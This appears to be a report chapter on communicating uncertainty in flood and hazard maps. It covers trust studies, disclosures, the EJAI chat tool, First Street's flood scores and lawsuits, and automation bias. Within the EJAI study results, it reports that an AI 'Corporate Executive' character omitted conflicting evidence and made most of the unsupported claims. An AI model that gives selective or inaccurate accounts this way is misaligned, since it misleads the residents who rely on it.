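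A writer who gives a frequency, such as "3 of 20 simulations", tells readers which cases are being counted. Frequencies may also change how people think about rare events. When Ebert and colleagues asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely", the average answer was just under 50, compared with 59 across all the ways they asked the question. They suggest that people who think about 100 slopes are more aware of how many won't avalanche. The lower answers were also closer to the truth, if Jamieson's 10% is about right. But participants were giving their own estimates, so the study doesn't show that they would understand someone else's estimate better if it were given as a frequency.

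Many warnings use a scale of danger levels instead of a probability. On the European avalanche scale, each of the five levels is supposed to be several times as dangerous as the one below. One Swiss study found that the risk to an individual roughly quadrupled from "low" to "moderate" and again from "moderate" to "considerable". The Scottish users imagined nearly equal steps, with average estimates of the chance of triggering an avalanche of 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%. Only about one user in ten, and one forecaster in five, gave estimates that rose by more with each step than with the one before.

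A flood map with five risk colours could mislead people who assume the steps between levels are equal. They would think level 4 is about twice as risky as level 2, but if each level quadruples the risk, it is 16 times as risky. The map-maker can avoid this by printing the probability beside each colour.

A range can describe an amount, such as 0.2 to 0.8 metres of water, or a probability, such as the 3 to 38% for site A, which is based on only 20 runs. A bare range doesn't tell readers whether the middle is more plausible than the ends, so their own opinions can influence how they read it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted ranges on those subjects. Giving the best estimate with the range leaves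 less room for this.

### Better decisions with a probability

A probability can be useful even if people read it imperfectly. In an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012), people with an imaginary budget for salting roads saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to pay for salt. If they didn't salt and the road froze, they lost money. According to *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, people who also saw the chance of frost made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. They also trusted the forecast more.

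The rule from the clinic example explains why the probability helps. If salting a road costs 1,000 and a frozen road costs 5,000, salting is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 20%. A forecast of 2°C alone suggests not salting, but adding a 30% chance of frost shows that salting is worth the cost.

Joslyn and LeClerc's finding on trust depends on how they measured it. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* points out that they asked whether participants would use the same type of forecast again. People may well want to keep using a forecast that helps them, even if they wouldn't call it accurate.

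Readers also have to recognise that they are looking at uncertainty. If a weather app shows tomorrow's afternoon temperature as a bar from 3 to 11 degrees, someone could easily take the ends for the night's low and the day's high. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a display of uncertainty for a definite forecast of something else. Floridians who thought the hurricane cone showed the size of the storm made the same kind of mistake. Naming the quantity in a sentence can prevent it, as in "The afternoon high will probably be between 3 and 11 degrees."

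### Trust in a number and trust in its source

People can trust a source without trusting an exact number. For example, someone may trust a mechanic who says that a repair will cost between 300 and 900, without relying on any particular figure in that range. So admitting uncertainty may not make the public trust officials and scientists less, though they often worry that it will.

In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues measured both kinds of trust in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, one group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it "could be somewhat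 higher or lower".

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The range did not detectably change trust in the report's writers, but the verbal statement lowered it from about 4.6 to 4.2.

Three more experiments varied the size of the uncertainty, the wording and the topic. The researchers then combined the results of all four experiments. They measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 usually counts as small and one of 0.5 as medium.

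| Effect compared with not mentioning uncertainty | Range with a best estimate | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Calling a number "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make the number seem more uncertain, so the word is a poor way to warn readers of uncertainty. People who viewed immigration negatively trusted immigration figures and their source less, but mentioning uncertainty had the same effect on their trust as on everyone else's.

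The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the new figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The respondents had volunteered for the survey and already trusted the statisticians, so they may not represent the wider public. The range also included the old figure of 3.8%, so the reported rise might not have been real. The researchers didn't ask whether readers had noticed this.

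Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. The effects on trust in the number were similar in most countries, although the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

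These averages may hide opposite reactions. In studies described in the 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, between 25 and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8 and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and made them trust the information less. Women with more education were more accepting of it and generally thought that patients should see it.

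### Do readers take in the range?

Ranges may preserve trust partly because many readers hardly take them in. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. In the third, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. That range runs from almost no fall to almost twice the stated figure, yet it made no significant difference to trust. When the researchers wrote the same limits as "±99,000", trust in the number fell by about half a point.

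Kerr and colleagues found something similar in a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain. Some participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die of Covid-19 in the coming week. Others also saw a range from 371 to 1,081 but rated the number no more uncertain than the first group did. The result was the same for deaths in the week just past, so it may not be only because people already assume that forecasts are uncertain.

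None of these texts gave the probability that the true value lay inside the range. Readers in the first experiment may have thought it had to, because "minimum" and "maximum" suggest hard limits. The numbers were the ends of a 95% interval, so the true value could lie outside them. The range may therefore have preserved trust partly because readers misunderstood it.

### A map experiment in which trust fell

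A newer study, *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, seems to contradict these results. It compared 161 people in two groups. One group saw six ordinary maps of US states, on subjects such as binge drinking and housing, with circles of different sizes showing the values. The other group saw maps of the same data with blurrier circles for more uncertain values. Participants rated how well 12 adjectives, including "accurate", "error-free", "fair" and "honest", described each map. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

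Trust was lower in the group that saw uncertainty. The odds ratio was 0.372, which is easy to misread. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an ordinary map had a 50% chance of getting a score of 5 or more, the odds would be 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Showing uncertainty would multiply those odds by 0.372, giving a probability of 0.372 / 1.372, or 27%. If the chance had been 80% to start with, the odds would fall from 4 to 1.49 and the probability to 60%.

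The paper reports that people who saw uncertainty were about 62.8% "less likely" to give a higher rating, but that figure is the fall in the odds. The probability falls less, by 46% and 25% of its original value in the two examples.

The more uncertainty a map showed, the less people trusted it. Compared with maps on which most states had low uncertainty, the odds ratio for trust was 0.473 for mostly moderate uncertainty and 0.324 for mostly high uncertainty. Trust did not differ significantly between maps with mostly low uncertainty and maps that showed none. The paper calls low uncertainty "trust-neutral", which is a little too strong. The odds ratio for that comparison was 0.614, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 1.4, so low uncertainty might reduce trust considerably or raise it slightly.

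The levels of uncertainty were also artificial. The researchers gave about 70% of the states on each map the same level and balanced the levels across regions, so that geography wouldn't affect the results. On real maps, uncertainty tends to cluster in certain places, such as states with small populations. The researchers acknowledge that a cartographer might choose not to map data that are mostly very uncertain. Readers would probably lose less trust in an ordinary map with a few uncertain areas than the overall result suggests.

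### Why the results seem to conflict

The format explains part of the difference. The map's legend described uncertainty as low, moderate or high, without numbers. Readers could learn that an estimate was based on "smaller or more variable samples", but not how far the estimate might be from the true value. This is closer to the verbal statement in the earlier experiments than to a numerical range.

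The size of the effect fits this explanation. By a standard conversion, an odds ratio of 0.372 equals a fall in trust of about 0.55 standard deviations, the same as the effect of the verbal statement on trust in a number. The comparison is rough, and the true figure for the map is probably smaller, because the statistical model removed some of the variation between people. The experiment tested only blur, so it can't show whether printed margins of error would have preserved more trust.

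The studies also measured different things. In the map experiment, ratings fell most for adjectives about accuracy, such as "error-free" and "correct". A map that openly shows uncertain values isn't free of error, so people who rated it lower on that point had understood it. Ratings for "fair" and "honest", which describe the map-maker, did not fall significantly. This matches the earlier studies, which found small effects on trust in the source, although with only 161 people the experiment could have missed a modest fall.

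Together, the studies suggest that people who notice uncertainty trust the data somewhat less, but mostly don't lose trust in whoever produced the data. It is less clear whether this applies to AI-made maps, because the sources in these experiments were report writers, civil servants, statisticians and map-makers. With an AI-made map, the source might be the company that built the model, the agency that supplied the data or the council that published the result, and readers may trust these to very different degrees.

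### When trust should fall

van der Bles and colleagues point out that people may never have thought of a number as uncertain, in which case it is reasonable for them to trust it less once they learn that it is. Keeping trust constant is therefore the wrong goal for a communicator. It is better to aim for trust that matches how reliable each number is. By that standard, the map experiment had a good result, because trust fell further when the maps showed more uncertainty. The result for the Covid-19 figures is more worrying. The true hospitalisation rate could have been twice the stated one, yet trust fell by only 0.15 points.

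Trust in the source should depend on other things, such as how accurate its past forecasts were and whether it discloses problems. Councillors would have good reason to distrust an engineer who knew about the culvert and kept quiet, but not one who told them about it.

Even a reasonable fall in trust can lead to a bad decision. In the wind-forecast experiments, a "low confidence" caption discouraged people from cutting the power when the risk was high. Doubt about a 50% forecast is no reason to act as if the chance were zero, since the true probability could as easily be above 50% as below it.

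For this reason, trust ratings are a poor target for developers. A system tuned for high ratings might leave uncertainty out or just write "estimated". Testing whether people make better decisions with the output, as in the road-salting experiment, is more useful.

### Rewriting the engineer's sentence

The phrase "roughly 15%, or much higher with a blocked culvert" gives no number for the blocked culvert, so councillors can't tell whether "much higher" means 25% or 90%. In the engineer's second set of runs, floods occurred in 12 out of 20, or 60%. The phrase also leaves out the period it covers and the small number of runs behind it. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, at the 95% confidence level.

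A better version would give the period, and a best estimate and range for each case. It would leave out "unlikely" and "likely", since different readers would take each word to mean different probabilities. It could read: "Site A has about a 15% chance of flooding during the building's planned life if the culvert stays clear (3 of 20 simulations, so perhaps 3% to 38%), and about a 60% chance if the culvert is blocked (12 of 20, so perhaps 36% to 81%)."

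## Disclosing sources, missing data and assumptions

The engineer's rewritten sentence gives councillors two probabilities for site A, one with the culvert clear and one with it blocked. It leaves out the age of the ground survey and whether the model includes the storm drains. A range can't include such facts, so somebody has to state them in words.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A useful disclosure covers the source of the data, their date, their resolution, any processing that changed the result, the assumptions that would change the answer, and what is missing. An invented one for site A might read:

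> We took ground heights from the state's aerial laser survey of March 2019 and river levels from the gauge at the town bridge, 1978 to 2025. The model calculates one water depth for each 30-metre square, and we estimated the map's finer detail from those depths. We removed isolated wet patches smaller than one square. We assumed that the culvert under the road stays clear. If it blocks, the chance of flooding rises from about 15% to about 60%. The road crew may know how often it blocks. We have no data on storm drains or on the car park that opened uphill in 2023.

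Councillors can see from the survey date why the estimate leaves out runoff from the car park. A 30-metre square could cover both the clinic and its garden, so a map that shows the water stopping at the front door is more detailed than the calculation behind it. The note should also describe any processing that can remove a hazard, such as the step in the First Street data that deletes flooding on land behind a dam.

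A flood model rests on more assumptions than a council will read about. The engineer can find the important ones by changing each in turn, rerunning the model and checking whether the decision changes. If assuming wetter soil raises the estimate from 15% to 16%, still below the 20% at which raising the floor is worth the cost, that assumption can go in a technical appendix. A blocked culvert raises the estimate to 60%, so the assumption that the culvert stays clear belongs beside the estimate. A blockage could also change the choice of site, because site B, at 35%, would then be safer if it doesn't drain through the same culvert.

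The sentence about storm drains is a *missing-data statement*, which names evidence that is needed to answer the question but that the system does not have. It helps readers distinguish "we looked and found no flooding" from "nobody has looked", which John Solum's family could not do. But people can only write such statements about gaps they have thought of.

### What a watermark can show

In January 2026, a US National Weather Service office published a map with invented towns in Idaho. In July, the State Department published a map that mislabelled African countries, and Reuters found an AI watermark in the image.

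A hidden watermark is a signal that an image generator puts in the picture for detection software to read. *Content credentials* do a similar job with a signed record attached to the file, which can list the tool that made the image and any later edits. A screenshot usually loses this record, but the watermark may survive.

The watermark gave Reuters evidence of how the African map was made, independent of the State Department's account. This is useful because readers who know that an image generator drew the labels have good reason to check them. But the watermark can't show whether the labels are accurate, since it would have been there even if every country had been labeled correctly.

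The absence of a watermark isn't reassuring either. When an AI agent writes mapping code, ordinary software draws the map, so no image generator is involved to add a watermark. A map with the lopsided 0.01-degree zone around a Boston school would pass a watermark check.

A label such as "AI-generated" describes how an image was made, but not where its data came from. Readers of the Idaho map needed to know the source of the town names. Writing this disclosure can also catch mistakes before anyone reads the map. An official who had to give a source for each name would have found none for the invented towns.

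### A chat system that names its gaps

Several local governments in North Carolina have paused approvals for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI depends on. Raleigh's council voted 7–1 for a six-month pause in October 2026. Residents who want to know how a data centre would affect their water supply have to combine information from county statistics, company reports and public testimony. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a map with an AI chat system to help them.

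The researchers first watched ten people assess a hypothetical data centre expansion. Five had a map and documents, and the other five also had an AI assistant. When evidence was missing, people filled the gap with assumptions. One person who couldn't find figures for freshwater withdrawals used another water indicator, unsure whether that was right. Those with the assistant tended to ask a question, accept the answer and move on without checking sources much.

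EJAI is designed to prevent both habits. A user selects a county on the map and types a question. One AI agent checks that the question is in scope, and another chooses which statistics, facility records, documents and testimony to fetch. A third writes a short answer with citations that open to an excerpt from the source. Labels distinguish company reports from academic papers, advocacy material, official documents and residents' testimony.

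If the evidence doesn't cover part of the question, the system adds a missing-data statement. In the researchers' example, a resident of Orange County asks how data centres could affect water and electricity costs. The answer cites local concerns about water and notes the lack of site-specific evidence on electricity bills. The resident can then ask officials for that evidence at a public meeting.

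Labels on individual sources don't show how balanced the whole collection is. Of EJAI's 107 documents, 77 are reports and disclosures from six technology companies, some dating back to 2003. The 44 public comments come from only three counties. An answer could cite every source correctly and still mostly repeat the companies' view, so the collection needs its own disclosure.

### Testing the citations and missing-data statements

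The researchers tested EJAI on 21 questions about water, energy, pollution and the local economy. They split the answers into 128 factual claims and had an AI judge compare each claim with the text the system had fetched. They then repeated the scoring with a newer, stricter judge.

| Measure | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by something the system fetched | 98.4% | 90.6% |
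| Claims supported by a source cited in the same sentence | 89.1% | 84.4% |
| Parts of the questions answered | 100% | 91.7% |
| Missing evidence acknowledged | 97.0% | 97.0% |

People's judgments suggest that the true level of support lies between the two figures. In a sample of 185 claims, human raters marked 9.5% as unsupported, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4o and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Two people judging the same claim agreed 88.6% of the time, so no judge could agree with every rater on every claim.

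Support also isn't the same as truth. A claim copied faithfully from a company's report counts as supported even if the company was wrong.

The second row matters more to a resident who clicks on a citation to check a sentence. Even by the lenient judge's count, about one claim in nine had no support in the cited source, and for simple factual questions the share was nearly one in four. The support was often elsewhere in the fetched material, where a reader who follows the link won't find it.

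To test the missing-data statements, the researchers withheld a type of evidence that the question needed. The system acknowledged the gap in 32 of 33 cases. In the other case, it defined "carbon-free energy" from general knowledge, which the interface labels as general knowledge. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were independent.

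The test also does not measure false alarms. A system that attached a missing-data statement to every answer would score 100%, and users would soon learn to skip the statements. It would be useful to measure how often a system reports a gap when the evidence is there.

A gap is probably easiest to notice when a whole type of evidence has been removed, because the search returns nothing. A gap is harder to notice when the search returns something that looks relevant but is out of date, or covers the whole county when the question is about one site. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues also wrote the questions from their own document collection, so the test favours questions it could answer. They suggest using questions from residents and public meetings next. EJAI ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer unsupported claims.

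EJAI also lets users consult two AI characters, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive, who argue from the same evidence. The Executive left out evidence that conflicted with its assigned priorities and answered only 23 of 27 parts of the questions. It also made 14 of the 20 claims in these tests that the sources did not support, including that data centres use "recycled water for cooling". When the two characters debated, they covered almost everything. A company's own chatbot might have similar gaps, with no opponent to point them out.

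### What users checked

In the main study, 15 people played residents preparing for a town hall meeting about a proposed data centre. Each person spent eight minutes with each of three versions: a map with documents, the same map and documents with an ordinary chatbot, and the full EJAI system. They thought aloud and then wrote a recommendation.

The researchers counted 5 instances of people verifying information with the map alone, 12 with the chatbot and 21 with EJAI. They counted 6, 13 and 5 instances, respectively, of people accepting information without verifying it. One participant distrusted a claim about new jobs after noticing that the evidence came mainly from Google.

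Some of the same people hardly questioned the map. One said that its built-in figures "felt, like, official". Another took the environmental statistics "at face value", and later explained that little on the screen showed where they came from. The chat answers had citations and source labels, but the map's figures had nothing similar. People may have checked the chat answers because the sources made checking easy, or because they were more suspicious of chatbots. The study can't show which explanation is right, but either way, citing sources in the chat probably won't make people check the map beside it.

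Pačes-Wiles and colleagues conclude that maps, like AI text, need to show their sources, dates and methods, as well as the limits of what a county average can show. On a printed map, a line under the legend could give this information. In an automated system such as the hazard mapper described earlier, fixed rules could stop the agents from deleting that line to reduce clutter.

The study is too small to show how much the missing-data statements helped. EJAI also differed from the ordinary chatbot in several ways at once, and the researchers treat the counts as descriptive. They measured checking but did not measure whether people reached better conclusions, and people may check more when a researcher is watching. A possible drawback is that participants drew on local testimony less often with EJAI (47 instances) than with the other two versions (74 and 71), perhaps because the AI characters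 took up their attention.

### Flood scores on house listings

House hunters in the United States can look up a climate-risk estimate for almost any address. First Street, whose Los Angeles data Schubert and colleagues examined, rates each property from 1 to 10 for flood, fire, wind, heat and air quality. Zillow, one of the largest property websites, added these ratings to its listings in September 2024. *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025) reports that Zillow stopped displaying them in November 2025, after the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a private database that supplies it with listings, questioned their accuracy. The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback* (2025) reports that the change affected more than a million listings. Zillow kept a link to First Street's website.

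According to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings*, the listing service had found whole neighbourhoods that were given a 50% chance of flooding this year and a 99% chance within five years. Some hadn't flooded for 40 or 50 years. If the chance had been 50% every year, the probability of going 40 years without a flood would be 0.5⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. Either the model was badly wrong there, or the risk had risen enormously, or the model counted shallow water that nobody had recorded as a flood. A disclosure that defined "flooding" would have helped to rule out the last explanation.

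The listing service then asked other websites to remove the probabilities and flood maps. RISMedia's *Zillow removes climate risk scores* (2025) quotes the service's chief executive, Art Carter, as fully supporting the display of the 1-to-10 scores, because they contain no specific probabilities. But the probabilities allowed him to spot the problem. A bare score is no more accurate, and it is harder to challenge, because nobody can say what record would contradict "9 out of 10", whereas forty years without a flood can contradict "50% this year". The avalanche study also found that readers tend to misjudge the steps on such scales.

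Business Report's *How climate risk scores are causing friction in the US housing market* adds that Redfin and Realtor.com, two other property websites, now let sellers opt out of the scores or limit how they appear. Sellers with high scores have the strongest reason to do so. A buyer who sees no score might assume that the risk is low or unknown, even though the seller has hidden a high score. The listing could prevent this by stating that the seller removed the score.

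### How far flood models agree about one house

Schubert and colleagues found that First Street's model and a local model of Los Angeles disagree about most of the area at risk. Bloomberg made a similar comparison in 2024, and the overlap was about a quarter, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026), a reprint of a later Bloomberg article. Both comparisons were between First Street's model and one from the University of California, Irvine, so they are better treated as one piece of evidence than two.

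The Nebraska Attorney General's lawsuit, *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc*, describes several broader comparisons, but its selection isn't neutral because the state wants to show that First Street's scores are too high. In the widest comparison, from October 2025, the Climate Financial Risk Forum compared property-level estimates from 13 companies, including First Street. One company could rate a property as highly exposed to flooding while another rated it as not exposed at all. The companies' estimates differed more for dates further in the future, and small differences in a property's recorded location could change the result.

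John Simeone was selling a home in New Hampshire that First Street gave a flood score of 9 out of 10, while another company, HazardHub, predicted an extremely low flood risk. First Street predicted a minor wind risk, while a third company predicted an extreme one. The flood rating on Zillow also linked to a report with a different address. After the Wall Street Journal asked about it, First Street corrected the address and lowered the flood score to 7.

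Past insurance claims can show whether a model predicts too much damage overall. In a February 2026 study that the lawsuit cites, Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm compared seven flood models. Three came within 4% of losses in the federal flood insurance programme. First Street's model predicted about twice as much damage as the claims suggested, and 1.38 times as many flooded properties.

This is evidence of overestimation on average, but it doesn't establish that the three more accurate models can identify the right houses. A model can get the national total right while placing much of the damage at the wrong addresses. The Real Deal also notes that nobody can check a forecast of future conditions for a single property against past records. First Street's scores cover the next 30 years, so past claims can test only part of what they predict.

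The most useful line on a listing might therefore be other models' estimates for the same house. A buyer who reads "9 out of 10 from one company, very low from another" knows that a local survey is worth paying for. But such comparisons are hard to obtain. In 2024, CarbonPlan, a non-profit that checks climate research, asked nine companies for small samples of their estimates. First Street replied that its data were available online, but its terms of use appeared to prohibit collecting them for many addresses.

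### Nebraska's case against First Street

Nebraska announced a lawsuit against First Street on 27 August 2026 (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against First Street for Harming Nebraska Homeowners*, 2026). The state accepts that all prediction models contain errors and doesn't ask for perfect accuracy. It argues that First Street broke consumer protection law by inviting people to rely on a flawed model without communicating the model's limitations.

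Several of the alleged omissions match items in the clinic example. The Nebraska Attorney General alleges that First Street calculates on a 30-metre grid and then refines the results to 3 metres. The state also alleges that First Street produces scores where it lacks important data on elevation, drainage and infrastructure, and that it can't account for work owners have done to protect their homes. First Street acknowledges these limits in some of its materials but, according to the state, not on the page for an individual property, where it describes the results as "transparent, unbiased, and peer-reviewed".

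First Street rated Laura Haldane's house in Asheville, North Carolina, 10 out of 10 for flood risk, but the house stayed dry when Hurricane Helene brought historic flooding to the city. After she complained and a local news outlet took up the story, First Street wrote that the house was in an "area of known limitation within our model" and that it had reduced confidence in the result. It later removed the rating. Staying dry in one storm doesn't prove the rating was wrong, but First Street's letter effectively disclosed missing data, and buyers needed that disclosure on the listing.

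Other arguments in the complaint are weaker. In South Sioux City, First Street rates 1,461 properties as having major or higher flood risk, while the federal maps put only 91 in a flood hazard area. The state presents this as a sign of exaggeration, but some of the difference is to be expected. Heavy rain causes most flooding in Nebraska, as the state says in the complaint, and the federal maps don't cover rain that overwhelms street gutters.

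The complaint also wrongly claims that a score of 6 for an Omaha house with a 74% chance of flooding over 30 years contradicts First Street's documentation. The documentation states that every property with at least a 99% chance scores 6 or higher, which doesn't rule out a 6 for a property with a lower chance. Still, a lawyer's misreading suggests that the scale needs a clearer explanation.

First Street's page for South Sioux City also lists coastal flooding as a flood source, although the city is about 1,000 miles from the sea. The state suggests this may be an unreviewed template. Readers who see generic text like this learn to ignore the disclosure, including any part that applies to their own house.

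First Street has answered some of these criticisms elsewhere. Its chief executive, Matthew Eby, told The Real Deal that the models rest on "transparent, peer-reviewed science" and that anyone can review the full methods on its website. These help specialists, but a buyer can't tell from them which weaknesses affect a particular address. The state also points out that peer review of a method doesn't cover the score for each house. In response to Schubert and colleagues, Eby argued that the best way to test a model is to compare it with real floods and insurance claims. Dusseau and colleagues later made that comparison, with the unfavourable results above.

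Some owners have complained that their score is far higher than a neighbour's. First Street has replied that each property has its own data and probabilities, which is reasonable, since a few metres of height can decide whether a house floods. It also generally refuses to change scores after individual disputes. This policy is defensible because owners with high scores have the most reason to complain, so correcting only their houses would gradually push the scores too low. But a wrong address or ground height is a factual error, and First Street could correct such errors for everyone and check neighbouring houses at the same time.

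By early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on the allegations in the Nebraska case and no known public reply from First Street. Johnson (2026), in *Florida AG sues climate analytics provider First Street over home risk scores*, describes a similar suit that Florida filed on 23 October under its own law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. MSCI, the financial data company that recently bought First Street, didn't respond to a request for comment on the Florida suit, according to Claims Journal.

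Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told Bloomberg that she had concerns about First Street's marketing. She also warned that such lawsuits could discourage companies from publishing climate-risk data at all, and said that models can disagree without anyone intending to deceive. A ruling limited to what First Street disclosed would leave companies free to publish uncertain estimates, but if the court treated disagreement with the federal maps as deception, publishing anything those maps leave out would become risky.

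### Whether disclosures change what people do

People often object that nobody reads disclosures, and experiments partly support this. The table of definitions helped readers of the climate reports only slightly, and readers of the Covid-19 figures hardly reacted to the ranges beside them.

*Expecting Climate Change* reports a more encouraging result from a large field experiment. Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024) worked with Redfin to test whether flood information affects how people search for, bid on and buy homes. According to the abstract, the website randomly assigned 17.5 million users to see listings with or without flood scores. The two groups were otherwise alike on average, so differences in their behaviour can be attributed to the scores.

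Redfin reports that the scores led people to bid on less risky homes, but only if they had been viewing homes with severe or extreme flood risk. Everyone else showed no statistically significant change in the risk of the homes they bid on. The Real Deal puts the effect on the sale prices of high-risk homes at roughly 1%. So people use a prominent disclosure when it contains bad news about a decision they are about to make.

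The experiment tested the scores, not notes about their limitations, so it doesn't show whether buyers would have noticed a line such as "our model is unreliable in this area", or what they would have done about it. In the wind-forecast experiments, a "low confidence" caption made people less likely to act when the risk was high. A line that also recommends a next step, such as a survey of the ground height, might avoid this, but this would need testing.

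The result also helps in judging how much the scores harm sellers. The Nebraska Attorney General cites a Zillow analysis in which 52% of homes with high flood risk sold, compared with 71% of those with low risk. The gap has widened since 2018, but it already existed then, years before Zillow displayed the scores, so the scores can't explain all of it. A randomized experiment is better evidence, and it found a much smaller average effect. However, an owner whose score is wrong doesn't deserve any loss, and a disclosure aimed at buyers may come too late.

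The second objection is that disclosure only shifts blame, because the publisher can always point to the warning. The Redfin experiment measured bids, so it doesn't show who should be responsible for a bad purchase. But the objection does apply to a disclosure like "Estimates may be inaccurate," which protects the publisher whatever happens and gives the buyer nothing to act on. People also can't reasonably be held responsible for a warning they must pay to read. First Street directs owners who dispute a score to the detailed information behind it, but Nebraska alleges that some of that information is available only after a free trial or payment.

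A disclosure does more than shift blame if it lets the reader act differently. The note for site A does this by naming the culvert and the people who know how often it blocks. In all three versions of the EJAI study, many participants recommended delaying the data centre or approving it only with safeguards, such as a requirement to disclose its water use, so the missing-data statements can't fully explain those recommendations. But a resident who knows which figure is missing can at least ask for it before the vote.

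## Why people over-rely on automated advice, and what reduces it

A note about a blocked culvert is useful only if councillors consider it before acting on the number beside it. People often follow automated advice instead of checking for themselves, even when the advice is wrong. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two mistakes. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when a council builds on land that a map wrongly shows as dry. An *error of omission* is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. For example, a home buyer might never ask about a storm drain because an AI summary of the property's flood risks doesn't mention it.

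### Why people stop checking

Accepting advice takes less effort than checking it. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that a systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, which covered software that advises doctors, linked wrong advice to errors of commission, in which users follow the wrong advice. The review found that these errors depended partly on how the software presented its advice and how much effort users put into verifying it.

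People may also assume that automated advice is better than their own judgment. In the annotation experiment, participants with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Part of that gap may be because the AI's arguments were more persuasive.

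Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A councillor with a long agenda is in that position. The problem affects both novices and experts, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice or training does not eliminate it. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

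### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in the advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that got almost all these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

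In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, but those who could ask the AI declined only 3%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

These participants weren't necessarily foolish to rely on the AI. Most had probably used AI systems that were right far more often than this one, and they had no warning that film trivia would be different. The experiments show the harm a wrong answer does when people have no reason to suspect it, but not how often AI systems are wrong. Newer models answered many of the same questions correctly.

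People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an AI. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong only 21%. Without this feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right was no more persuasive. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for false answers, so it may have been more persuasive than a system that makes an honest mistake.

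This matters for maps because feedback varies widely with the subject being mapped. People can check a temperature forecast the next day, but they may live in a house for 30 years without learning whether the map of once-in-a-century floods they relied on was right.

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave 32 people 20 seconds to choose among four coffee machines in a two-storey building, weighing walking distance against queue length (*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*). An AI suggested one of the machines, and in three of every eight trials its suggestion was not the best.

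Participants wearing an augmented-reality headset accepted about a quarter of the AI's poor suggestions when it displayed an ordinary floor plan, and nearly half when it showed the machines through the walls. They found distances and queues harder to judge in the see-through view, so checking the AI's suggestions took more effort. Most of those using the floor plan (22 of 32) preferred to make their own choice first and then compare it with the AI's.

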